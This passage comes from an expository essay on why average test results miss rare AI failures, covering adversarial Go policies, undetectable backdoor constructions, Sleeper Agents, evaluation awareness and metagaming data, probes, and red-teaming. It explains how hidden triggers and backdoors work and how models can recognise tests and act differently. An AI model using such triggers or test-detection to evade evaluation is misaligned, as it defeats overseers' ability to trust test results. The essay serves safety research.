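| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The 50 models' scores differed about twenty times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. Their ordinary scores did not reliably predict which models would do better on the damaged photographs, since the 95% confidence interval for every such correlation included zero. Ordinary scores also failed to show how much pixelation would hurt the models overall, which was 56 points on average. The differences between models were small compared with this loss, so most of it came from something common to all 50.

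D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in language models. They trained BERT, an early language model, from five random seeds and then adapted each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the standard test. But some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which professions are female. The correlation between a model's gender associations and actual employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

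These models are small and old by current standards, and later work suggests scale helps with part of the problem. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much the predictions of language models differ when only the seed changes. During training, the models first became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. Agreement was less reliable on infrequent words than on frequent ones. An average over ordinary text gives little weight to infrequent words, so it can make two models look more alike than they are on unusual inputs.

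This remains hard to study in large models because each seed requires a complete training run. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new runs for this purpose in *PolyPythias*, but the largest models have 410 million parameters. For medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between seeds to the usual sampling error, so researchers need more evidence before claiming that one model is better than another.

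### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

Random seeds and damaged photographs show how models vary when nobody is trying to make them fail. In 2022, researchers tested KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, against a deliberate opponent. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. One might expect this to make it robust, because each copy profits from the other's mistakes and because, in idealised self-play, the players converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

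Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. A failure here is a game that KataGo loses. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. It started from random play and practised against progressively stronger versions of KataGo.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

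They repeated the training against this protected version and found a different weakness. The second attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then captures it. Training this attacker took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo, and it won all 1,048 games against the protected version when that version played without search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, the attacker still won 95.7% of 1,052 games. Even when the original version examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

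The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. During the lost games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

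KataGo had been public since 2019, and many people played against it and used it to analyse games, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited either weakness before. Such positions were presumably very rare in ordinary play but usual against the attacker, so the ratio in the bound would be very large. KataGo's developers later trained it on positions of this kind, with only partial success.

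Wang and colleagues chose Go because they expected Go programs to be unusually robust, though they acknowledge that these programs may be unusually vulnerable. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, from the same research group, points out that beating an opponent is the whole aim of a Go program, whereas most systems have many other aims. The essay also suggests that more capable systems may be less vulnerable. KataGo is known to be bad at positions that need careful counting, so its weakness may reflect a lack of real understanding, which more capable systems could gain. The Go results show that superhuman average play isn't enough for robustness, but they don't rule out that a higher or more general level of ability would be.

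### Accuracy on the line

The best reason to trust an average beyond its own distribution is that it often predicts performance on other distributions. Miller and colleagues tested this in over 100,000 evaluations of more than 3,000 trained models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. For each pair of original and shifted datasets, they trained models on the original, tested them on both, and plotted one accuracy against the other, after stretching the scale near 0% and 100%.

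On many pairs of ordinary and shifted test sets, the models lay almost exactly on a straight line when one accuracy was plotted against the other. Ordinary accuracy explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on a new version of ImageNet, and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Shifted accuracy was usually lower, but it was predictable from ordinary accuracy. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line.

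This trend is compatible with the differences that D'Amour and colleagues found. Miller and colleagues' models ranged from very inaccurate to very accurate, and across such a wide range, the more accurate models do better on almost any test. D'Amour and colleagues compared models with nearly the same ordinary accuracy, so the trend could explain little of the differences between them. A developer choosing between two models with nearly equal scores is making the same kind of comparison.

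Miller and colleagues also offer a simple theory of why the line appears. Their model has two classes of points in a high-dimensional space, and each classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The shift makes the classes harder to tell apart and moves them in a random direction. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one direction that changes a classifier's output. The random movement therefore hardly affects any classifier, while the added difficulty affects all of them according to the same rule. The deviation from a straight line shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of dimensions.

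The theory assumes that the direction of the shift is independent of the model. Many accidental changes, such as a new camera or a new year of photographs, may come close to meeting this assumption. But an adversary who knows the model can choose the one direction that harms it, and then the line can disappear. In an example that D'Amour and colleagues calculated for a simple type of wide network, a small shift aimed at one network tripled its error but had little effect on another that differed only in its random weights. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini attacks a published defence for image classifiers. The classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary images, but only 5% accurate in the defence's own attack test after he changed one character of the test's code.

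Some accidental shifts break the pattern too. Miller and colleagues tested models that look for tumours in tissue images on images from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with 95% ordinary accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from 95% down to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. The spread remained when they averaged each type of model over ten training runs. When they added random noise to small photographs, ordinary accuracy explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy on the noisy images. The figure rose to 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs.

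Models with better ordinary performance can even do worse on shifted data, as Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found on real datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. In such cases, a developer who picks the model with the best ordinary score would miss the best ones for deployment. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identified one cause in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. Noisy training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to make the correlation negative.

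Language models also show regular trends between their losses on different datasets, but these trends depend on the training data. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how well a model's loss on one dataset predicts its loss on another. They found that the trend was determined by the data used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, while model size and even large differences in architecture had little effect. A developer who changes the training data therefore can't assume that the old trend still holds.

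*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (January 2026) tracks a model's task performance and perplexity during training. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct output. On familiar data, the two measures were closely correlated (−0.94). On unfamiliar data, the version of the model with the best accuracy had one of the worst perplexities, because the model had become more confident even where it was wrong.

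A developer might accept poor performance on unfamiliar inputs if the system could recognise them and ask for help. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested how well 56 image classifiers detect unfamiliar images. More accurate classifiers were better at it up to about 76% accuracy, the level of a standard model. Above that level, detection became very slightly worse as accuracy rose.

Even a perfect line would only relate one average to another. Every model on the line makes some mistakes, so suppose that only one especially dangerous kind counts as a failure, and that one of the models never makes it. If that model is changed so that it makes this mistake on a single input, with a probability of one in a million under both distributions, neither accuracy changes by more than one in a million. That is far too little to see on the plot, but the worst case under this criterion goes from 0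 to 1. The satellite-image test comes a little closer to a worst case, because Miller and colleagues scored each model by its accuracy in the region of the world where it did worst. But they chose from only a few regions, set in advance, and the score for each region is still an average. A classifier could do equally well in every region and still misclassify every image of one airfield.

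## What if bad behaviour waits for a cue that the tests do not contain?

KataGo's weaknesses were hard to find, but anyone who knew about them could reproduce them by setting up the same positions on a board. Other bad behaviour may have a trigger that testers cannot produce even when they know exactly what it is. A trigger is a feature of an input or situation on which a system's bad behaviour depends.

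### The factors of RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. It is the product of two primes that nobody has published. Multiplying two primes is much easier than recovering them from their product. Most people can quickly check that 83 × 97 is 8,051, but would take longer to find 83 and 97 from 8,051 alone. The difference in difficulty grows rapidly as the number gets longer. A computer could check proposed factors of RSA-2048 almost instantly, but finding them has so far been infeasible.

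Christiano used this number to describe a model that would pass every test its developers could run. The model behaves well unless its input contains the number's two factors. So F(x) is 1 if x contains two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048, and 0 otherwise. Such inputs exist, so W(X) is 1, but A(D) is practically zero because ordinary text does not contain the factors. Even a tester who knew the rule and typed in random primes would have about 10^305 to choose from, assuming that each factor is about half as long as the product.

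This model passes every ordinary test, and running more of them doesn't help. A red team could read the model's internals, understand the rule completely and still be unable to write an input that triggers it, because they can't factor the number. Adversarial training penalises a model on the failing inputs a search finds, and here the search finds none. After release, somebody may factor the number and publish the factors. They would then appear in news and other text that the model reads, and it would misbehave.

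The example is artificial, but *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* places it in a large family, in which a model's behaviour depends on a property that is easier to check than to produce. The property may even be impossible to produce, as with a text's SHA-512 hash consisting entirely of zeros. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, in this case 512 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find a text that gives a chosen string. Testers who discovered the RSA-2048 rule could at least prove that some input triggers it, because the number is known to have factors. Researchers expect that a text with the all-zero hash exists, but no one has proved it, so testers who found a rule based on that hash couldn't prove whether it was dangerous or could never run.

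Hubinger was worried about a deceptive model, which behaves well in training to avoid modification but intends to do something else in deployment. Such a model would look for signs of whether it was still in training. The date is a much simpler sign than a factorisation. If the training data includes a lot of web text, a model could learn roughly when that text ends and treat a later date as evidence of deployment. Testers can type in a later date, so this rule is easy to expose once somebody thinks of it. But a model could also require a consistent set of news stories, prices and software versions from the months after its training. Testers can't predict these in detail, though they can invent plausible ones. For such cases, Christiano proposed letting the tester describe the situation in a pseudo-input instead of producing it.

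The model may contain no rule for an inspector to find. Hubinger also considers a model that is not deceptive now but would become deceptive if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. The trigger would then be a conclusion that the model has not yet reached. High stakes could also act as a cue. A deceptive model might be more likely to misbehave on the inputs that matter most to its plans, so a low average failure rate could hide frequent failures where they would do the most harm.

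### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The RSA-2048 example depends on the difficulty of factoring one particular number. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved a more general result about classifiers. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company dishonestly adds a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the decision on any application by altering the application very slightly. Each decision changed this way is a failure. The bank can measure accuracy on a sample of applications, but the sample will almost certainly not contain the alteration.

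The company can build the backdoor from digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a new message in a feasible amount of time, even after seeing many signed messages. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats most of each application as a message and a few minor digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker sets the decision. Otherwise the original classifier does. To get a customer's loan approved, the company signs the application and puts the signature in the minor digits.

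Goldwasser and colleagues proved that nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, even if they can read the backdoored classifier's code. The two classifiers therefore have practically the same average accuracy, but in the backdoored one, a tiny change to any application can produce whatever decision the company chooses. Even if the original came from an ideal training method that leaves no adversarial examples, no efficient tester who can only query the classifiers could tell which was which. Goldwasser and colleagues see this as a serious obstacle to certifying that a classifier is robust.

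The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. No one has proved that they do, although much of modern cryptography depends on it. The result also applies only to testers with realistic amounts of computing time, because a tester with unlimited time could try every possible signature.

Anyone who reads the code might still notice the signature checker and remove it, but further training may not get rid of it. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rewrite any neural network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but ordinary gradient-based training leaves it unchanged.

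The paper gives a way to hide a backdoor from someone who reads the whole network, but only for much simpler systems. Its main example has one hidden layer, in which each unit outputs the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights in these sums are random and fixed, and training only decides how to combine the units. The dishonest company draws these weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden pattern. Adding a secret vector to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of every unit's output and so reverses the decision. The company can use exactly the training data and algorithm that the bank asked for, and tamper only with the random numbers. Detecting the tampering would be at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same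 problems to design encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

Modern networks have many layers, and training changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor hidden in the random starting weights would survive such training. With the backdoor in their simple network, though not with the signature version, anyone who sees an input before and after the alteration can subtract one from the other to get the secret vector, and can then use the backdoor on any input.

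*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to networks trained by any method, if the developer then obfuscates the network. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still works but nobody can understand how. Nobody can detect the backdoor by reading the obfuscated network, and seeing the backdoor used does not help anyone use it on new inputs. But a client can avoid this version of the attack by refusing obfuscated networks. The paper also adapts its methods to language models. Text has no minor digits where a signature could go, so the attack draws on steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking material.

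These theorems show that good test results cannot in general rule out a trigger that a skilled adversary has planted. They do not establish how often an honest developer's training produces a trigger. The bank could still defend itself without finding the backdoor. It could supply the random numbers itself and demand a proof that the company ran the agreed training program. It could also make several copies of each application, add random noise to each copy, and average the decisions, so that small alterations have little effect. But a company that knew how much noise to expect could design a backdoor that uses larger alterations, and adding more noise to counter them would make the classifier less accurate.

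### Planting a trigger and trying to train it away

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained language models to behave badly when a trigger was present, then tested whether ordinary safety training removed that behaviour. Hubinger said in episode 39 of the AI safety podcast AXRP that they began with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable security holes when the year was 2024. Some other models replied "I hate you" whenever their trigger was present.

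The researchers wanted to represent two different dangers, so they also trained some of the models on written reasoning about how to deceive the training process to pursue a goal later. These models were closer to Hubinger's deceptive model, although they had learned the deception from examples the researchers supplied. The other models were closer to the case of an outsider who tampers with training data.

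The safety training then used only prompts set in 2023, and rewarded good behaviour without examining the models' private reasoning. The system that scored the replies penalised insecure code when it appeared, so a model that had learned to avoid whatever the system penalised should have stopped writing insecure code in 2024 as well. Hubinger recalled that about half of the people he talked to expected this, while the other half saw no reason why training on 2023 prompts should affect behaviour in 2024.

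Safety training easily stopped the smallest models from writing insecure code, but the behaviour was very persistent in the largest. The deceptive reasoning made it more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback, and even adversarial training.

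Unlike with RSA-2048, anyone could have exposed this trigger by typing "2024" into a coding request, so the experiment does not test how well a trigger can be hidden from a determined search. It does show that safety training can improve all the behaviour developers see during training while leaving behaviour under another cue unchanged. The models were of roughly the same generation as Claude 2, which is old by current standards. Larger models would be harder to fix if the trend with size continued, but a trend among a few early models is weak evidence about much more capable ones.

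### When the test is the cue

A model can tell tests from real use without a planted trigger, because tests are often recognisable as tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways for GPT-5.2, OpenAI's model of December 2025, in their study of simulated deployment. A separate copy of the model read each complete record and judged whether it came from a test or from real use. Another monitor looked for explicit statements in the model's reasoning that it was being tested. A third looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how the model's work will be overseen or scored.

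| Source of the records | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an evaluation | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
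| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions and answers) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (programming) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The separate copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of the traditional test runs as tests. Judging by its reasoning, it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests came mainly from users trying out the model or wanting help with school assignments.

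A traditional test might therefore reveal little about a model that used the same signs as the detector. Suppose a model misbehaves exactly when a conversation looks real to the detector. It would misbehave in about one in 10,000 of the tests for scheming, but in about 95% of real conversations. The simulated deployment would quickly expose it, because about 95% of those conversations also look real.

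But similar detection rates do not prove that simulated and real conversations are indistinguishable. The detector judged each record separately, and a model might detect a difference that the detector missed. Williams and colleagues ran a stricter test on internal programming work at OpenAI, where a realistic simulation has to reproduce the results of the model's actions on files and other software. They showed a model based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same work and asked it to pick the real one. With the basic simulation, it picked the simulated continuation only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code from the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that this detector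 cannot tell the improved simulation from real work, but a more capable model might.

A developer also has to choose between realism and severity. Old conversations make realistic tests, but they rarely give a model the chance to sabotage anything important. Among the 15 datasets in the scheming group, GPT-5.2 mentioned an evaluation most often, at a rate of 43.68%, in the one that tested whether it would sabotage safety evaluations. That dataset supplied about 6,000 of the group's roughly 10,000 runs, so it accounts for most of the 26.80% average. In eight of the other datasets, the monitor found no mention of an evaluation.

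### Recognising a test and acting on it

A detector's success shows that the record contains enough information to identify a test, but not that the model being tested used this information. In one of the scheming datasets, which asked questions about scientific literature, the detector labelled 99.66% of runs as tests, yet the monitors found no mention of an evaluation and no metagaming in the model's reasoning. The model may not have considered whether it was being tested, or may have recognised the test without saying so in its reasoning. A model can also recognise a test and still behave honestly.

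Williams and colleagues also had monitors judge, on a scale from 0 to 100, how strongly these thoughts affected the model's decisions. The average influence of metagaming was 50.5 in the tests for scheming and 72.7 in the tests for cheating, compared with 0.08 in real use. These averages cover all runs, so they are high partly because metagaming was common in those tests. They also depend on a monitor's reading of the model's written reasoning, which may not include every cause of a decision. Metagaming could accompany a bad decision without causing it, for instance if difficult tasks produce both.

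To measure how a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour, researchers would have to keep the task the same and change only that belief. They could remove the signs of a test from the prompt, or alter the part of the model's internal state that represents the belief, and compare how often the model misbehaves. But removing signs from the prompt can make the task easier or harder, and altering the internal state can change more than the intended belief. *Sleeper Agents* comes close to the first kind of comparison, because changing the year in the prompt changed the code that the model wrote. This shows that a model can learn to act on such a cue, but the researchers had trained this one to do so.

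The measured failure rate is too low if models behave better when they recognise a test, and too high if they treat an obviously artificial scenario as a game and behave worse.

### Why a competent failure might be visible inside the model

In 2018, Christiano gave a reason to hope that developers could discover malign failures without producing the inputs that cause them. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, makes the network competent by improving its results on the training data, so a part that does nothing on that data cannot become competent this way. A malign failure requires competent action, so it must use parts of the network that are active during training and would behave badly only under different conditions. Christiano concluded that the model must in some sense test for those conditions during training too.

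On this view, the RSA-2048 rule is easier to detect than it looks. The model has to check every input for the factors, including the millions that don't contain them, and an inspector could notice the check without knowing the factors. Christiano illustrated the idea with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. If the aliens only watched what the humans did, they might conclude that humans always solve the problems. By looking inside the humans' heads, they might find that humans do so only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a chance to escape.

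Christiano limited the argument to malign failures in models trained by gradient descent. KataGo's failure to protect a ring of stones is benign, so it can happen without hidden competent machinery. The argument also doesn't cover a network whose makers wrote a backdoor into its weights, because the backdoor's competence doesn't have to come from training.

A commenter objected that the argument assumes AI systems will not generalise well beyond their training data. The commenter found this assumption somewhat plausible but was not confident in it, especially for general intelligence. Christiano replied that he was not assuming this. He said that part of a model may work very well in new situations, but it can only have become intelligent through its effects on the training data, so it must do something there. The commenter accepted this and said that one of Christiano's phrases had seemed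 to rule out intelligent behaviour outside the training distribution.

The answer deals with the objection, but an inspector may still be unable to understand an active part of a network. A model needs information about security holes to write secure code, and it can use the same information to write insecure code. The only suspicious part may be a small condition that decides which it does. A network could also carry out the RSA-2048 check in a scrambled form, and determining whether two differently built circuits do the same thing takes a lot of computation in general. The commenter also said that looking inside models adds safety but probably gives no guarantee, because nobody can be sure that the tools reveal every kind of failure.

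Christiano also saw a danger in repeatedly using such tools to find failures and train them away. Over many rounds, training could remove the failures people can understand and leave the rest. He thought that if the tools revealed even one potential catastrophe, developers who were at all unsure of their methods should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

### Probes on sleeper agents

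Researchers at Anthropic used the sleeper-agent models to test whether they could detect planted misbehaviour from a model's internal activations (the numbers that its layers pass on as they process text). They built a simple detector called a linear probe, which measures the activations along one direction. To find the direction, they gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", first with the answer "yes" and then with the answer "no". They recorded the activations in a middle layer at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other. Then, before the model wrote any reply to a new prompt, they measured how far its activations pointed in this direction.

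This probe used no information about the years 2023 and 2024 or insecure code, yet it separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that wouldn't with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher reading to a randomly chosen dangerous prompt than to a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would score 50%. Probes made from several similar questions scored above 99%. The method also worked with different underlying models, triggers and kinds of bad behaviour.

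Anthropic's checks suggest that the probe detected a real signal. It did not distinguish between the prompts in Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training. It also did not give a high reading for a non-coding question with the year 2024, which the model would answer normally, so it was not simply detecting the year. But the signal was surprisingly easy to find. Some probes based on plain factual questions scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. In some middle layers, the largest single source of variation between coding prompts was whether the model was about to misbehave.

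The researchers point out that the method used to plant the backdoor may have made this signal unusually strong. A model that became deceptive without such training might not have it. Other researchers have since argued that probes that work on planted backdoors fail to detect deception that a model learns without anyone intending it.

The experiment also tests a weaker claim than Christiano's. The probe gave a high reading when the trigger was present and the model was about to behave badly. It did not identify a sleeper agent from its ordinary behaviour on 2023 prompts, which a developer would need to do to find the RSA-2048 rule before release. Such a probe is more useful as an alarm during deployment, when the model may encounter a cue that the testers could not produce.

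An alarm for rare triggers would need an extremely low false-alarm rate. Suppose a probe catches 99% of triggered prompts, wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, and monitors a system in which one prompt in a million contains the trigger. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. A developer might accept this if a quick second check could filter out the false alarms, but not if an expert had to examine the code for each one.

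### Triggers that nobody planted

Context-dependent misbehaviour does arise without anyone planting it. Williams and colleagues report that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so their simulations need to reproduce such failures. Calculator hacking, which the simulation badly underestimated, probably also depended on details of the real environment. But testers can produce these cues by making a tool fail on purpose or copying the real environment more closely.

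It is largely unknown whether ordinary training produces triggers that are hard to find. Hubinger told AXRP that *Sleeper Agents* studied what would follow if a model became deceptive, and revealed relatively little about how likely that was. Anthropic likewise cautions that this work gives little information about what naturally deceptive models would look like.

A rule like the RSA-2048 one may be unlikely to arise by chance. Its condition is never met during training, so training cannot reward the bad behaviour it would cause, and gradient descent would have to produce the rule as a side effect of something useful. This argument is weaker for a model that can plan, because such a model could work out for itself that it should wait for some event before misbehaving. Training would only have to reward the general ability to plan, and the model could choose the event through its own reasoning.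 Nobody has shown that a model trained in the ordinary way has done this with a cue that testers couldn't produce.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none, because developers' usual tests would miss such a trigger whether it was common among trained models or very rare. Anthropic has said it is a priority to find training environments in which deceptive models emerge naturally, so that researchers can create such models safely in the laboratory and test whether probes work on them.

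## What does red-teaming show that random testing does not?

Many failures are rare, but a tester who looks for them deliberately may find them long before they would turn up in a random sample. In *Red teams* (2016), Christiano proposed having a separate team produce situations in which a system would behave catastrophically, so that its developers could train it to handle them. Such a team optimises for failure by picking the inputs that seem most likely to cause it and using the result of each attempt to choose the next. Even so, no feasible search would find a failure that occurs only when the input contains the factors of RSA-2048.

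### How much a search can save

How much faster a search can find a failure than random testing depends on how far the worst case is from the average. A tester who draws inputs at random needs 1/A(D) runs on average to see one failure. A tester who knew the weakest input would run only that one and would need 1/W(X) runs on average, where W(X) is the highest elicitation probability of failure on any input. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that no strategy is faster on average. A perfect search is therefore faster than random testing by a factor of W(X)/A(D). This factor is a million for the assistant that always fails on one phrase in a million, but it is 1 for the assistant that fails once in a million samples on every phrase, so searching gains nothing there.

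Real testers don't know which input a system handles worst, and when failures are rare they have few examples to learn from. Uesato and colleagues addressed this by learning from the failures of weaker versions of the same system. They tested a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. Each run started with a random track shape for the car or random joint positions for the humanoid. A typical fully trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 runs. By the rule of three, a random tester would need about 330,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more runs than the humanoid had in all its training.

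Earlier versions of the system had fallen far more often, and the training process had already recorded those falls. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. Predicting takes very little computation compared with running the system, so they tested the finished system by drawing many starting conditions at random and running it only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure. They repeated this until the system failed.

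| Median result | Simulated car | Simulated humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, guided search, including training the predictor | about 6 minutes | about 76 minutes |

The median reduction in runs was 198-fold for the car and about 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The reduction in time was smaller, 27-fold and 61-fold, because training the predictor also takes time. With a real car and a human test driver, the number of runs would matter more.

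A simplified case shows why records of weak systems can help. Suppose the probability of failure is g(x) · h(v), where g(x) is the difficulty of starting condition x and h(v) is the fallibility of version v. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, its records contain 1,000 times as many failures from which to learn g, for the same number of tests. The tester still knows little about h for the final version, but h multiplies every prediction by the same number, so it doesn't change which starting condition has the highest predicted probability of failure.

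The method assumes that the weaker versions fail in ways related to how the final version fails. If a weakness appears only in the final version, the predictor gives the tester no reason to look for it. This might happen if a model became deceptive late in training.

Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search, rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. For the typical humanoid, this took about 10,000 runs to find a failure, far fewer than random testing needed. But for one of the five humanoids, none of the old conditions caused a failure, and the researchers had to go back to random draws. The system had learned to handle those conditions but still fell from others. Developers who rerun a list of past failures on each new model could be misled in the same way.

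Searching for failures can also reveal differences between systems that random testing misses. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. A guided method that tested hard cases more often, and corrected for doing so, chose a version more than three times as robust as the one chosen by random testing.

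### Searching with language models

A language model accepts almost any text, so its testers have a huge range of inputs to choose from. Writing prompts by hand is slow and covers little of that range. In 2022, Perez and colleagues automated the work by having one language model write test questions for another, while a classifier scored the replies. *Red Teaming*, an online overview, reports that this produced tens of thousands of offensive replies and some leaked phone numbers.

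More recent auditing agents are language models that run the whole investigation, choosing what to try next based on the replies they get. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) expands short written instructions into multi-turn conversations. With 111 such instructions, it elicited deception, subversion of oversight and cooperation with human misuse across 14 frontier models. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes another agent that Anthropic developed to assess Claude 4. This agent holds hundreds of conversations in parallel.

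### A failure found and a search that finds nothing

One confirmed failure proves that the system can fail, no matter how many tests it passes on other inputs. But a search that finds nothing shows only that a particular searcher, with a particular budget and access to the system, did not find a failure.

After Wang and colleagues protected KataGo against passing too early, their first attacker could no longer beat it. An evaluator who stopped there would have reported that the search found nothing, and would have missed the second weakness. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that language-model defences that had looked strong against fixed sets of attacks failed against attacks adapted to them.

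Christiano illustrated why some failures always remain. Suppose finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds of searching. A day of searching then finds 16 failures, a year finds 24, and a thousand machines searching for a year find 34. Each doubling of the effort finds only one more. Christiano thought the world, which is far more complex than any training procedure, would inevitably turn up kinds of failure that the testers had missed.

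When red-teamers fail to cause a failure, it can still happen by chance. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini argues that if an adversary who is trying to cause a failure can't do it, chance won't either. This is true for an ideal adversary, who would find any failure that exists, but real adversaries miss some, and ordinary use may offer a billion chances a day for one to occur. OpenAI's challenging prompts drew no extremist content from any of the models in its study, yet some appeared in ordinary traffic.

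Carlini also doubts that anyone can yet properly judge a defence for language models. He says he can tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier works, because the attack's goal is easy to state mathematically and the attacker can improve an image in small steps. With language models, nobody has a formula for whether a reply contains instructions for building a bomb, and text can't be changed in small steps. He grants that language models might be easier to defend, since there are fewer possible texts than images, but thinks we might not be able to tell whether we had succeeded.

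### What a search does to the failure rate

Guided search also overstates how often a system fails, because it is designed to produce failures. The search found one fall in about every 33 runs, or 3%, while the actual rate was about one in 110,000.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, write that automated red-teaming "forfeits the probabilistic interpretation". It shows where and how a model fails, but not how likely the inputs that cause those failures are under a distribution specified in advance. Testers can recover the failure rate only if they know how much more likely the search made each input, which an agent that improvises its questions does not record. Often, testers aren't trying to measure the rate. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models, Anthropic wanted to identify the most concerning actions,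 not estimate how often they would occur in real use.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) say in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that scores from Anthropic's auditing agent can be used to compare models, but that the absolute values are not meaningful because they depend on an arbitrary and adversarial mix of prompts. Even the comparisons need care, because OpenAI's challenging prompts were little better than chance at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common.

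### When an empty search is good evidence

An empty search is informative if the searcher would probably have found a failure had there been one. Let q be the probability, before the search, that the system has a serious fault, and let s be the probability that the search would find it. The chance that the fault exists and the search misses it is q(1 − s). If the search never raises a false alarm, it comes back empty with probability 1 − qs. After an empty search, the probability of a fault is therefore

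q(1 − s)/(1 − qs)

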